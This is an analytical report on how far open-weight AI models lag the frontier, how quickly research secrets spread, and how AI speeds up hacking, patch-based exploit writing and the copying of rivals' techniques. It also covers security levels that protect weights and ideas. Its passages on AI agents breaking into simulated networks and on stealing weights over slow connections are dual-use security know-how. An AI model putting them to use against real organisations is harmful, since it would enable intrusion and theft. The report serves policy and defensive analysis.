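Epoch AI combines dozens of tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 on it, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. In October 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had lagged the leader by an average of three months since January 2023. For January to May 2026, it found an average lag of four months.

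For the newer figure, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available on each day and found the last date when no model was significantly better. For example, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 came out on April 20, 2026 with a score of 151.6. The first closed model to beat that score, Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), had come out five months earlier, on November 18, 2025. But the scores are uncertain, so Epoch AI counted an open-weight model as level with an older closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of simulated re-estimates. Without this allowance, the average gap grows from four months to six.

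Epoch AI separately estimates that Chinese models, open and closed, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. This figure is higher partly because, until mid-2024, several of the strongest open-weight models came from Meta and the French company Mistral, while Chinese developers were further behind.

Another method measures the time between a closed model first reaching a given score on a test, say 50%, and an open-weight model doing so. In the spring of 2026, about 110 such measurements on 17 tests gave a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones.

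A leaderboard measures the gap in points instead of months. On LM Arena, people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which, and their votes determine each model's rating. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) found that the leader's margin over the 10th-ranked model fell by 53% between July 2024 and September 2026, and its margin over the 50th by 66%. If the margin over the 10th-ranked model had started at 100 points, the leader's share of votes against that model would have fallen from about 64% to about 57%. A longer list of models would by itself bring tenth place closer to the top, but the number of developers within 100 points of the leader also grew 2.4-fold.

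Several estimates of the gap date from the second half of 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports tests of hacking skills from July. Barry's later *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a cybersecurity version of Epoch AI's index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data from METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a task AI models can complete. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 3, 2026) identifies the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched each open-weight model on an index from Artificial Analysis. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 8, 2026) has the newest results. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November, hacked three new simulated networks about as well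 as a closed model that Anthropic had released in June. AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held since July.

| Measurement | Period | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's index, open-weight models | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI's index, open-weight models | January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 without the allowance) |
| Epoch AI's index, Chinese models | Since 2023 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
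| Score thresholds, public tests | Spring 2026 | 4 to 6 months |
| Score thresholds, private tests | Spring 2026 | 8 to 10 months |
| AISI, hacking | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, length of tasks | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Barry, hacking | August 2026 or later | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, best open-weight model (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | December 3, 2026 | 3 months |
| Raschka, best American open-weight model (Amazon Ergo) | December 3, 2026 | 6 months |
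| AISI, hacking | December 8, 2026 | Broadly the same as in July |

Other American companies that keep their weights private are closer to the leader than any of these followers. In Epoch AI's May 2026 data, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 156.6 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 156.2. The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, according to Epoch AI, so Google and Anthropic were less than three months behind. The margins of error are larger than the differences between these scores, so the true order may have been different.

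### Why the measurements disagree

The measured gap depends most on the choice of tests. Open-weight models do worse on private tests, and Epoch AI thinks a plausible reason is that their developers tune them more aggressively to public ones. Evaluators also often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and faulty setups there may lower the scores and account for part of the difference.

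The gap may also be larger on longer tasks. In AISI's July tests, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on 70 narrow hacking tasks. AISI also ran it in a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In that test, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

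The gap also depends on the day it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights, and 29 days later the same model was 93 days behind. Studies that measure the gap on release days therefore tend to find smaller gaps than Epoch AI, which averages over every day.

Sources also disagree on whether the gap is growing or shrinking. By the threshold method, it was smallest around the release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. On Artificial Analysis's main index, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that the gap shrank from nearly ten months in December 2024 to 3.4 months in June 2026. *Prediction* (Dborin, 2026) extended the trend on the same index and forecast that the gap would reach zero on December 3, 2026. Dborin doubted this forecast because the average gap across 18 separate tests had stayed just under five months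 the whole time. On December 3, Raschka found a gap of three months using a related index.

A single index is a poor measure of a trend over several years. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) call it a mistake to judge all past models by one set of tests, because each test reflects the era in which it was made. Models from 2023 score so low on today's hard tests that their ranking is partly noise.

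Many tests also have a highest possible score, which makes any gap shrink in the end. If the leader answers 98% of questions correctly and the follower 96%, they are two points apart, but the follower makes twice as many mistakes. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, work out when such convergence must happen. They compare a developer whose spending on computing power grows exponentially with one on a fixed budget, both of which benefit from better chips and methods. If P(C) is the performance that a developer gets from effective computing power C, the gap after t years is

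P(bᵗC₀) − P(aᵗC₀), with b > a > 1

Fogelson and colleagues prove that this gap goes to zero for every measure with an upper limit. For a measure without one, the gap goes to zero only if performance grows more slowly than log log C, which is itself extremely slow. The length of the tasks a model can complete has no upper limit and grows much faster than log log C, so a richer developer can stay ahead on it indefinitely.

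### Why a gap is not a rate of spread

A follower could be four months behind because its researchers independently make the same discoveries four months later, or because it receives a steady flow of stolen or leaked ideas. The gap alone is not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

The two are hard to separate in the data of Raman and colleagues, who found that developers improve most where they are weakest. For every additional 10 points by which a developer trailed its best rival in a category such as math or coding, its next release gained 4.8 points more. Gan's model, in which know-how from the leader closes a fixed fraction of the gap each month, would produce this pattern. But the pattern would also appear if companies noticed their poor results in math and paid for more math training data. Raman and colleagues make no claim about the cause.

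Followers also have less computing power, which puts them behind even if the leader has no secrets. In Epoch AI's data, Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about one eleventh of the computing power used for GPT-5, released it less than six months after GPT-5 and came within two points of its score. If the computing power needed for a given result halves every eight months, the figure RAND cites, general progress over that time reduced the requirement by a factor of 1.6. Distillation could account for much of the remaining factor of seven, and the rest might come from tuning to tests, secrets obtained from rivals or Moonshot's own discoveries. The calculation is rough because Epoch AI labels its figure for GPT-5's computing power speculative.

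Finally, outsiders can test only the models that companies let them use. A developer that leads by four months in public comparisons actually leads by seven if its unreleased model is three months ahead of its product. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic evidently believes it knows useful things that its rivals do not, and no public test measures how useful they are.

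### Computing power or secret technique?

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate what companies gain from computing power from what they gain from private technique. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with each model's training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. They then fitted the equation

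ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀ C + δ + ν + ε

Here y is the score, adjusted for guessing, and C is the training compute. The term δ depends only on the period of a model's release, so it captures progress that all developers share. The term ν depends only on the company and represents its "secret sauce". The term ε covers whatever is particular to one model.

Each of these effects is equivalent to multiplying computing power by 10^(effect/β). The estimate of β is 0.789, and shared progress between the first period and the last is 0.692. Since 10^(0.692/0.789) is about 7.5, a developer in early 2023 needed about 7.5 times as much computing power as one in late 2024 to get the same score.

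Computing power explains 32% of the variation among all 809 models and 45% among those of ten major developers. Company-specific technique explains 14 to 18% in these two groups, and shared progress explains much less. More than a third of the variation is specific to individual models. Even within one company, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency gets 41 times as much out of its computing power as one at the 10th.

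Mertens and colleagues also compared pairs of models. One pair, Meta's Llama 2 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, had the top scores in the first and last periods. The other consists of an early model that scored above 15% and the smallest later model from a major developer that did so. The table divides the change in ln(y / (1 − y)) between the four causes, in rounded figures:

| Cause | Top score, Llama 2 (30%) to GPT-4.5 (85%) | Smallest model above 15%, Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
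|---|---|---|
| Computing power | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Company-specific technique | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Particular to the model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

At the frontier, extra computing power accounts for more than 100% of the improvement. Private techniques matter far more to developers of small, cheap models. Major developers needed one-fiftieth as much computing power to pass 15% at the end of the period as at the beginning, and shared and private techniques contributed about equally to that reduction.

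These results suggest that a rival who learned all of a leader's secrets would still be behind without the leader's chips. But Mertens and colleagues' "secret sauce" estimate also counts good datasets and teacher models, so a company that distills somebody else's model well appears to have a secret of its own. For example, they find Microsoft about 60 times as efficient as small developers, but Microsoft trained its small Phi models partly on text that OpenAI's models had written. The estimate can also miss real secrets, because it assigns each company one fixed level of efficiency. A technique that a company discovered midway through the period is therefore counted as specific to the models that used it, not to the company.

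The study's largest limitation is that it leaves out ten models that reason at length before answering, including o1, because the data do not show how much computing power they use while reasoning. It therefore excludes the method behind o1, the clearest recent example of a valuable secret. When Mertens and colleagues added the ten models, progress at the frontier depended less on computing power, though computing power remained the most important cause. They also relied on an outsider's guesses about training compute for the largest closed models, but the main pattern held without those models.

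### Working backwards from the gap

The lead in time equals s/r, where s is the in-house share and r is the rate of spread. The average life of a secret is 1/r, which equals the lead divided by s. With a lead of four months and a share of 0.3, the average secret lasts 4/0.3, or about 13 months, and r is about 0.9 a year.

The share of 0.3 came from Kokotajlo's guess about how much research would have to take place inside one company. Mertens and colleagues' figures allow a rough check. Between Llama 2 and GPT-4.5, private technique contributed 0.3 and shared progress 0.7, so private technique made up 30% of the gain from better methods. In the comparison of small models, it made up just over half. The agreement with Kokotajlo at the frontier is mostly luck, because Mertens and colleagues' 0.3 is the difference between Meta's efficiency and OpenAI's, and the estimate for OpenAI is too uncertain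 to rule out zero.

Nobody knows the true share, and the answer depends heavily on it. The next table gives the average life of a secret for a three-month gap like Raschka's, the four-month gap, and a nine-month gap like the one on private tests.

| In-house share | 3-month gap | 4-month gap | 9-month gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 30 months | 40 months | 90 months |
| 0.3 | 10 months | 13 months | 30 months |
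| 0.5 | 6 months | 8 months | 18 months |
| 1.0 | 3 months | 4 months | 9 months |

A four-month gap is consistent with either strong or weak secrecy, depending on what share of their new ideas leaders find themselves. If they find only a tenth, the gap means that they keep those ideas secret for more than three years. If they find all of them, the secrets get out in four months.

Other adjustments could lower or raise the 13-month estimate. If half the gap comes from the leader's extra chips, secrets last about seven months. If rivals need three months to master each idea, the idea stays secret for about ten months. But if rivals rediscover ideas as often as they obtain them, ideas would take 27 months on average to reach rivals through spread alone. If the leader has an unreleased model three months ahead of the public one, the estimate would rise to 23 months.

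Accelerating progress shortens a lead, much as a leak does. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's finding that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. If the pace of all research doubles every 18 months, the same four-month gap implies that secrets last 27 months instead of 13.

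An average gap of about a year is plausible. Mansfield found that American manufacturers learned the details of a rival's new product within about a year. The one AI secret with a fairly clear timeline also fits, since about 14 months passed between OpenAI's early progress on reasoning models in November 2023 and the release of R1. But neither comparison shows whether the know-how spread to followers or they rediscovered it themselves.

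### What four months is worth

METR's main measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. In early 2025, METR estimated that the horizon was doubling about every seven months. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

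A leader whose horizon doubles every D months can handle tasks 2^(L/D) times as long as a follower L months behind can. For a four-month gap, that ratio has risen from 1.5 at the old pace to 2.2 at the new one. For a nine-month gap, it has risen from 2.4 to 5.7. Public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's newer, harder tasks. A follower four months behind would manage about 18 hours at the old pace but only 12.5 at the new one. To keep the ratio at 1.5, that follower would have to halve its lag to about two months.

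In September, Mozilla estimated that the horizon of open-weight models was doubling every 3.9 months and that of closed models every 5.5 months. At those rates, open-weight models would eventually have caught up. METR's newer figure suggests that the best models have been improving faster since then. If their horizon doubles every 3.6 months, Mozilla's 4.4-month lag means that the leader can handle tasks 2.3 times as long as open-weight models can, up from the 1.7 times that Mozilla calculated.

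Other measures also show faster progress. Epoch AI reports that the top score on its index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November 2026, which Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief* as above the earlier trend for reasoning models.

The gap in months has not shrunk to match the faster pace of progress. If the rate of spread had doubled along with that pace while the in-house share stayed the same, the gap should have halved. Instead, Epoch AI's estimate rose from three months to four, and Raschka's latest figure is three. This fits Kokotajlo's 2019 guess, in which know-how spreads at roughly its old rate while research speeds up. The support is weak because leading developers have also been publishing less and have bought far more chips than their followers, and either change could hide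 an increase in leaks, spying or distillation. If the in-house share had doubled, for example, the rate of spread could have doubled too without changing the gap.

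## How AI changes hacking, copying and reverse engineering

AI models became good at hacking and research mostly within the past year, so the measured gaps may only be starting to reflect these abilities. An attacker can use AI to find a way into a developer's network, and a rival can use it to rebuild an innovation from a hint. The developer can also use AI to repair its software and reach the next discovery sooner.

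### Attackers and defenders look for the same flaws

To find a flaw, an AI agent reads a program's code and looks for an input that its programmers didn't expect, such as a name longer than the space reserved for it. It runs the program on that input, checks whether the program crashes or gives away data, and tries again. Attackers and defenders both search this way, but an attacker's agent then uses the flaw to take control of the computer, while a defender's agent writes a repair. On CyberGym, an academic test of this kind of search, models found under 20% of the flaws at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

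A simple model shows what decides who gains. Suppose the attacker and the defender each find a particular flaw at a rate of λ a year, and a repair takes T years to reach everyone who uses the software. If neither has a head start, the defender's chance of closing the flaw before the attacker finds it is

½e^(−λT)

If the defender gets the AI h years earlier, and h is at least as long as T, the chance rises to

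1 − ½e^(−λ(h − T))

The table starts with a flaw that each side would take ten years to find on average.

| Speed of search | Defender's head start | Time to install the repair | Chance that the defender wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| As before | None | 3 months | 49% |
| 100 times faster | None | 3 months | 4% |
| 100 times faster | None | 1 day | 49% |
| 100 times faster | 4 months | 3 months | 78% |
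| 100 times faster | 4 months | 1 day | 98% |

If AI speeds up the search for flaws but not the repairs, attackers win almost every time. A defender with both quick repairs and a head start wins easily, but an attacker may need only one of many flaws. With 20 such flaws, the defender's chance of closing all of them in time is about 70% in the last row and under 1% in the row above it.

Closed models reach a given level of hacking skill some months before open-weight ones. AISI regards those months as time for defenders to prepare, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. Anthropic's Glasswing program was an attempt to give defenders such a head start.

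The age of a system matters too. Old code contains a limited supply of flaws that people have overlooked for years. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports that researchers at Talos, the security unit of the technology company Cisco, expect the surge in discoveries to level off once AI has worked through that supply. But a machine that nobody can update stays vulnerable indefinitely because its flaws can't be fixed, so attackers eventually succeed.

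### Many flaws found, few repaired or exploited

Software makers and researchers published 93,450 flaws in 2026 through November 9, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Talos found that publications had risen 105% in a year, while additions to the US government's list of flaws used in real attacks had risen 37%. Additions to the list therefore fell by about a third relative to publications. Microsoft's October update listed 1,415 flaws, and attackers had already exploited one of them.

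Exploitation is growing nonetheless. Greig (2026, *Google*) reports that Google's analysts counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The monthly rate rose by about two-thirds.

Anthropic's public ledger shows how far repairs lag behind discovery. On November 2 it listed 37,966 possible flaws that the company's models had found in open-source software. Outside security firms had checked 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). Anthropic had reported 5,087 to the software's maintainers, and the ledger listed 217 as fixed.

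VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, called this "a staggering failure". *Glasswing* (2026), from the German site KIberblick, compared that verdict with Anthropic's dashboard and found a higher count of 629 repairs, including those by maintainers who never answered Anthropic's report. Even so, maintainers had repaired only about 12% of the reported flaws. Anthropic says human checking limits the pace, and maintainers have to check the reports again. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used program curl, spent hours on five flaws that Mythos had supposedly confirmed, and he confirmed only one, which was of low severity.

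The ledger is also relevant to independent rediscovery. The number of duplicates on it rose from 2 in early September to more than 1,600 in early November, although Anthropic updates it in large batches, so the increase was probably less sudden than it looks. In *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), Anthropic cut the time it gives maintainers before it publishes a serious flaw from 90 days to 30, starting in January 2027. It said that a flaw one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another, so it no longer expects a flaw to stay private for months.

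Something similar could happen to training techniques. If rival developers' models start to produce the same ideas within weeks of one another, the leading developer's secrets will lose their value even if none leaks. The comparison is loose, because any model can inspect the same public code for flaws but has much less to inspect when a technique is unpublished.

### Cheaper attacks

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers used security-testing software that lets a model run hacking tools on its own, with either cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The agency gave no figures. It had seen no new kinds of weakness, found the attacks noisy and easy to detect, and thought ordinary good practice would have prevented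 nearly all of them.

A test that AISI published a week later is more relevant to AI developers. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the simulated network of a fictional company that produces sensitive commercial research. The network has fairly strong security and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, with its safeguards against hacking switched off, broke in and completed the attack in all twelve attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all eleven attempts that ran to the end, and the slightly older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. If the attempts were independent, GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate on this network is at least 78%, with 95% confidence.

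The attacks were also cheap. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports a median cost of $168 per success by GPT-6.2 Astra, and the fastest success took 5 hours and 18 minutes. RAND's lowest class of attacker, the hobbyist, has a budget of up to $1,000. Hobbyists can't normally get GPT-6.2 Astra without its safeguards, but the NCSC expects open models to reach comparable ability during 2027.

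A real developer would be a harder target. The simulated network was smaller than most companies' networks and had no cloud systems, and nobody was watching it or trying to stop the attack. A setup mistake also gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI had intended. The NCSC warned that the result didn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organization, but it thought the latest models could possibly, or even probably, break into some British companies' networks.

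### What changes for a frontier developer

A frontier developer has unusual advantages as a defender. It can use its best model on its own systems before anyone outside has access, and its paid engineers can install a repair without waiting for a volunteer. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) also reports that Anthropic has set up restricted computing clusters for sensitive models. The 18,000 figure is hard to interpret because Anthropic did not say how serious the problems were or how many remain. AISI tried the same approach on a smaller scale, and in two weeks its staff used frontier models to find and fix several real problems in its research platform.

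Better software security does little to stop an employee who copies files or records meetings, and AI can also help such spies. The AI-made transcripts in the prosecutors' case against Alfozan would once have taken an assistant weeks to produce.

The effect on a leading developer's advantage depends on how much spying is done through software. In the earlier example, spies expose secrets at a rate of 0.2 a year. Suppose half of this comes from hacking.

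| Effect of AI on hacking | Lead if the leader keeps disclosing | Lead if it discloses nothing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 months | 7.2 months |
| Hackers succeed three times as often | 3.0 months | 5.1 months |
| Hackers succeed a third as often | 3.9 months | 8.3 months |

The public evidence from 2026 shows that attackers' costs have dropped steeply and that defenders who depend on volunteers and old machines are falling behind. It does not show which of the last two rows is closer to the truth for frontier developers.

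### A repair is a hint

Google's analysts think attackers may find it easier to study published patches than to look for unknown flaws. An attacker gives an AI model the versions of a program from before and after a patch. The model uses the changed lines to locate the flaw, works out what was wrong and writes an attack. It can then test the attack on an unpatched copy and find out within seconds whether it works.

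Rebuilding an innovation works in much the same way, though the tests take longer. Suppose an engineer hears that a competitor trains its reasoning model by rewarding only correct final answers. An AI agent can write the training code, choose settings, test it on a small model, work out what went wrong, then change something and try again. A published paper gives the agent more to start from. If the innovation is in a released product, the agent can send the product thousands of questions, measure the speed and price of the answers, and build small models to see which design behaves the same way.

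A hint reduces the number of approaches a developer has to test, and an AI agent reduces the engineering time each test takes. For example, there might be 200 plausible ways to reproduce a result, only one of which works, and testing each might take an engineer two weeks and cost $10,000 in computing power. A hint could narrow the 200 to five, and an agent could do the two weeks of engineering in a day.

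| | Average time | Average cost of computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer without a hint | 200 weeks | $1 million |
| Engineer with a hint | 6 weeks | $30,000 |
| Agent without a hint | 100 days | $1 million |
| Agent with a hint | 3 days | $30,000 |

A hint saves both engineers' time and computing power because it lets a rival skip failed experiments, while an AI agent saves only the time. A rival with many chips and few good engineers therefore gains most from agents, while a rival with good engineers but few chips still needs the hint.

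Agents also narrow the gap between skilled and unskilled followers. In the earlier example, a rival that needs a year to put an escaped idea to use is 7.2 months behind the leader, and one that needs three months is 4.5 months behind. If agents cut both times to one month, each rival is 3.9 months behind. The weaker company gains far more because agents supply engineering skill that the company would otherwise have to hire.

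### How well agents can copy research

PaperBench, a test that OpenAI published in April 2025, measures how well AI agents can reproduce the results of 20 recent AI papers without the original code. It breaks the work into 8,316 small requirements, such as writing a particular function or matching a particular number. The best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21%. On three of the papers, people with doctoral-level training scored 41% after 48 hours. The agents were much better at writing plausible code than at getting it to run and produce the published results.

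METR's RE-Bench, from November 2024, compared AI agents with human experts on seven research engineering tasks, such as making code run faster on a chip. With two hours for each task, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts scored slightly higher, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the agents. The agents tried many ideas quickly but often failed to build on what they had learned.

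Both results come from 2024 models and are badly out of date. In March 2025 the best model's time horizon on METR's tasks was only about an hour, but an eight-hour research task is well within the range of today's public models. A paper is also an unusually detailed hint. A competitor who overhears one sentence has to work out all the details a paper would have included.

Sigrid Jin quickly copied the leaked Claude Code by having OpenAI's Codex, a publicly sold agent, rewrite it, though this was a program and not a training method. A leading developer that sells such agents gives its competitors much of the engineering skill they need to copy its work.

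### Experiments still need chips

When AI agents speed up engineering, experiments become the bottleneck. Suppose reproducing a technique takes nine weeks of engineering and three weeks of waiting for training runs. Agents that do the engineering ten times faster cut the total from 12 weeks to 3.9. A follower with a tenth of the chips might wait 30 weeks for the same runs, so its total falls only from 39 weeks to 30.9.

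A follower can avoid some of the wait by testing an idea on a small model first. In January 2025, Jiayi Pan and colleagues at Berkeley used the approach behind DeepSeek's R1-Zero to train a small model to solve number puzzles, for about $30 in computing power. They showed that the method worked, but their model could not compete with R1. Some techniques work only in large models, so a follower who tests them on a small one may wrongly reject them.

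The leader has the same tools or better. If its agents are four months ahead, they can handle tasks about twice as long as the follower's can, and the leader can use them to make new discoveries while the follower copies old ones. Kokotajlo and Davidson agreed that AI would speed up copying almost as much as research if both sides had equally good systems. A follower can nearly match the leader's systems by buying access to its best public model, but not if the leader keeps a better one for itself. AI copying is therefore somewhat more dangerous to a leader that sells its best agents than to one that holds them back.

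### The AI 2027 forecast

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario of how AI might develop over the following years. One of its supplements, *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), gives numerical estimates of hacking and theft for a fictional leading American company and its Chinese rival.

Dean rated the security of model weights and of algorithmic secrets separately. A company reaches level 3 for weights if it has a 95% chance of stopping RAND's class 3 attackers, such as criminal groups and disgruntled employees, from stealing the weights within two months. The levels for secrets are based on a much smaller theft, in which the attacker succeeds by getting 1 kilobyte (roughly 170 words) of the 10 most useful kilobytes that the company produced in the past month.

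Dean expected secrets to be harder to protect than weights because they are so much smaller. He compared 1 kilobyte of secrets with 2 terabytes of weights and called the difference about a millionfold, but it is actually a factor of two billion. Even the weights could be stolen over a slow connection. Dean expected them to take up 8 terabytes by December 2026, which a thief could send in two months at 12 megabits per second, slower than many home connections. To prevent this, a developer has to restrict the traffic leaving its data centers.

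Most of the forecasts for the end of 2026 can now be compared with events:

| Forecast for December 2026 | What has happened |
|---|---|
| The best AI can do half the hacking tasks that take a top team of five 5 hours | In April a model completed a simulated attack that would take one expert about 20 hours, and newer models have since broken into a better-protected network |
| The Chinese rival is about six months behind | AISI found open-weight models four to seven months behind in hacking in July |
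| AI doubles the pace of AI research at the leading company | METR found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as before |
| China has begun merging its AI companies into one national project | Chinese companies still compete, and Moonshot released new open weights in November |
| Of 2,000 staff with access to important secrets, 20 are passing them to the other side | No public case fits, but hidden spies would not appear in public |
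| Weights are at security level 3, secrets at level 2 | No developer has published a test that would show this |

Dean was close on hacking, though perhaps slightly too cautious. His figures imply that the length of task AI can handle would double about every five months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI estimated in February 2026 that it was doubling every 4.7 months, down from an earlier estimate of eight, and that newer models then exceeded that trend. AISI's measure differs from Dean's because it compares models with individual experts and requires the models to succeed 80% of the time. METR's figure for the pace of progress is also broader than Dean's because it includes the effect of more chips.

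The estimates of spying are based on much less evidence. Dean assumed that 0.5% of the relevant staff were compromised in 2024, roughly the share among the most important people on the Manhattan Project, and that this would rise to 1%. Ten people at a security workshop estimated a 51% chance that a group of 200 top researchers on a US government project would include at least one spy or coerced person, despite efforts to prevent it. That is about 0.4% per person, close to Dean's starting figure, but the workshop estimate is still an opinion. Level 2 for secrets looks plausible if the charges against Alfozan are true, because an employee falls within class 3.

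Dean predicts that China will steal the leading American model's weights in early 2027. At a workshop in 2024, 21 of 27 participants agreed that a state would most likely steal an American company's frontier weights before 2030. Such a theft might not become known quickly. The ten people in the later poll gave the US government a 47% chance of discovering one within a month.

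## How developers keep secrets, and how automated research changes who knows them

Dean's security ratings for model weights follow a scale that RAND published in 2024. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have since extended the scale to algorithmic insights. Their version has five levels of security measures. Each level should stop the class of attacker with the same number, and it includes all the measures from the levels below it.

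| Level | Attacker | Main additions | Cost to research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hobbyist hackers | Software that detects intruders, private copies of AI models for internal tests | Almost none |
| 2 | Individual professional hackers | Encrypted devices, sharing only with teams that need to know, exit procedures for departing staff | Small |
| 3 | Criminal groups, disgruntled employees | Formal compartments, monitoring of staff behavior, no personal devices or removable drives | Noticeable |
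| 4 | Most operations by foreign intelligence agencies | Separate encryption keys for each compartment, two-person access, rooms shielded against radio signals, travel rules | Changes how the whole company works |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Isolated buildings, security clearances, one compartment per person, no remote work | Severe, since security takes priority over keeping research running |

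Most frontier developers may already have the first two levels, which are largely ordinary good practice. Level 3 resembles what defense contractors do. Level 4 also affects employees' private lives. Staff must report certain relationships and take vacations, during which a replacement might notice something odd. The company also sets "canary traps", giving each recipient of a document a slightly different false detail so that a leaked copy identifies the leaker.

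At level 5, researchers might have to live on site, and the company makes no exceptions to its security rules even when a critical system fails. The buildings and clearances can take years to arrange and may require the government's help, so a developer that waits until it needs level 5 will get it too late. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that levels 1 to 4 can "likely" stop the attackers they are designed for, but for level 5 they say only that someone could plausibly claim this.

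They describe the drawbacks but don't estimate how much research would slow down. Their experts agreed about the lower levels but disagreed about the higher ones. Those with a background in intelligence mostly considered shielded and soundproof rooms essential against foreign governments, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that the rooms were worth the money. Most people on both sides of the argument about productivity accepted that strong security was necessary and expensive, but they disagreed about whether a particular company's secrets justified the disruption.

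### One question between two teams

A developer can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but its staff need to know its ideas to do their work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore make compartmentalization their central security measure, which means splitting secret information so that each person or system holds only the part it needs. A thief who gets into one compartment learns only a fraction of the company's secrets.

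In one fictional example, a company's training team has found a recipe that saves a lot of computing power. Dr. Chen, who works on training data there, needs to know how well the recipe works with different mixtures of data. Without any security, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and Chen downloads it to her laptop. At security level 1, the company encrypts and logs the exchange, but a hacker with any employee's password can still open the recipe.

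At level 2, Dr. Chen's manager asks the head of the training team, who sends a summary of how the data affects the results but leaves out the recipe. At level 3, the teams have code names, Alpine and Summit. A researcher with access to Alpine writes the summary, and software logs the transfer and raises an alert because nothing has passed between the two teams before. At level 4, two people in Alpine must approve the request, and the summary carries a hidden mark that identifies Dr. Chen's copy. Alpine has its own encryption keys, so a hacker who controlled every Summit computer would find the summary but could not read Alpine's files.

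At level 5, Dr. Chen doesn't know who works in Alpine. She sends her question through an office whose staff can see who is asking but not the technical content. Two Alpine researchers write the answer, a security officer reviews it, and it goes to Summit on a storage device, with two people required to be present.

Dr. Chen gets her question answered at every level, but she gradually loses the chance to learn things she didn't know to ask about. If the recipe would work twice as well with a kind of data that her team throws away, she will find out only if the person writing the summary mentions it. She may also spend weeks on an experiment that Alpine has already tried without success.

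If a company divides 500 researchers into 25 sealed groups of 20, only 4,750 of the 124,750 possible pairs can still talk freely, or about 4%. The loss to research is smaller than this drop in contact, because the people with most to say to each other usually work in the same group. But AI researchers need to combine ideas from different groups unusually often, because training data, model design and the layout of the chips all affect one another.

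### How much delay is worth accepting

The formula for a leader's lead gives a rough limit. Suppose compartments halve the rates of both leaks and spying in the earlier example, where the leader finds 30% of its new ideas itself.

| | Lead before | Lead after, at the same research speed | Slowdown that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader discloses nothing | 7.2 months | 14.4 months | 59% |
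| Leader keeps disclosing | 3.6 months | 4.8 months | 32% |

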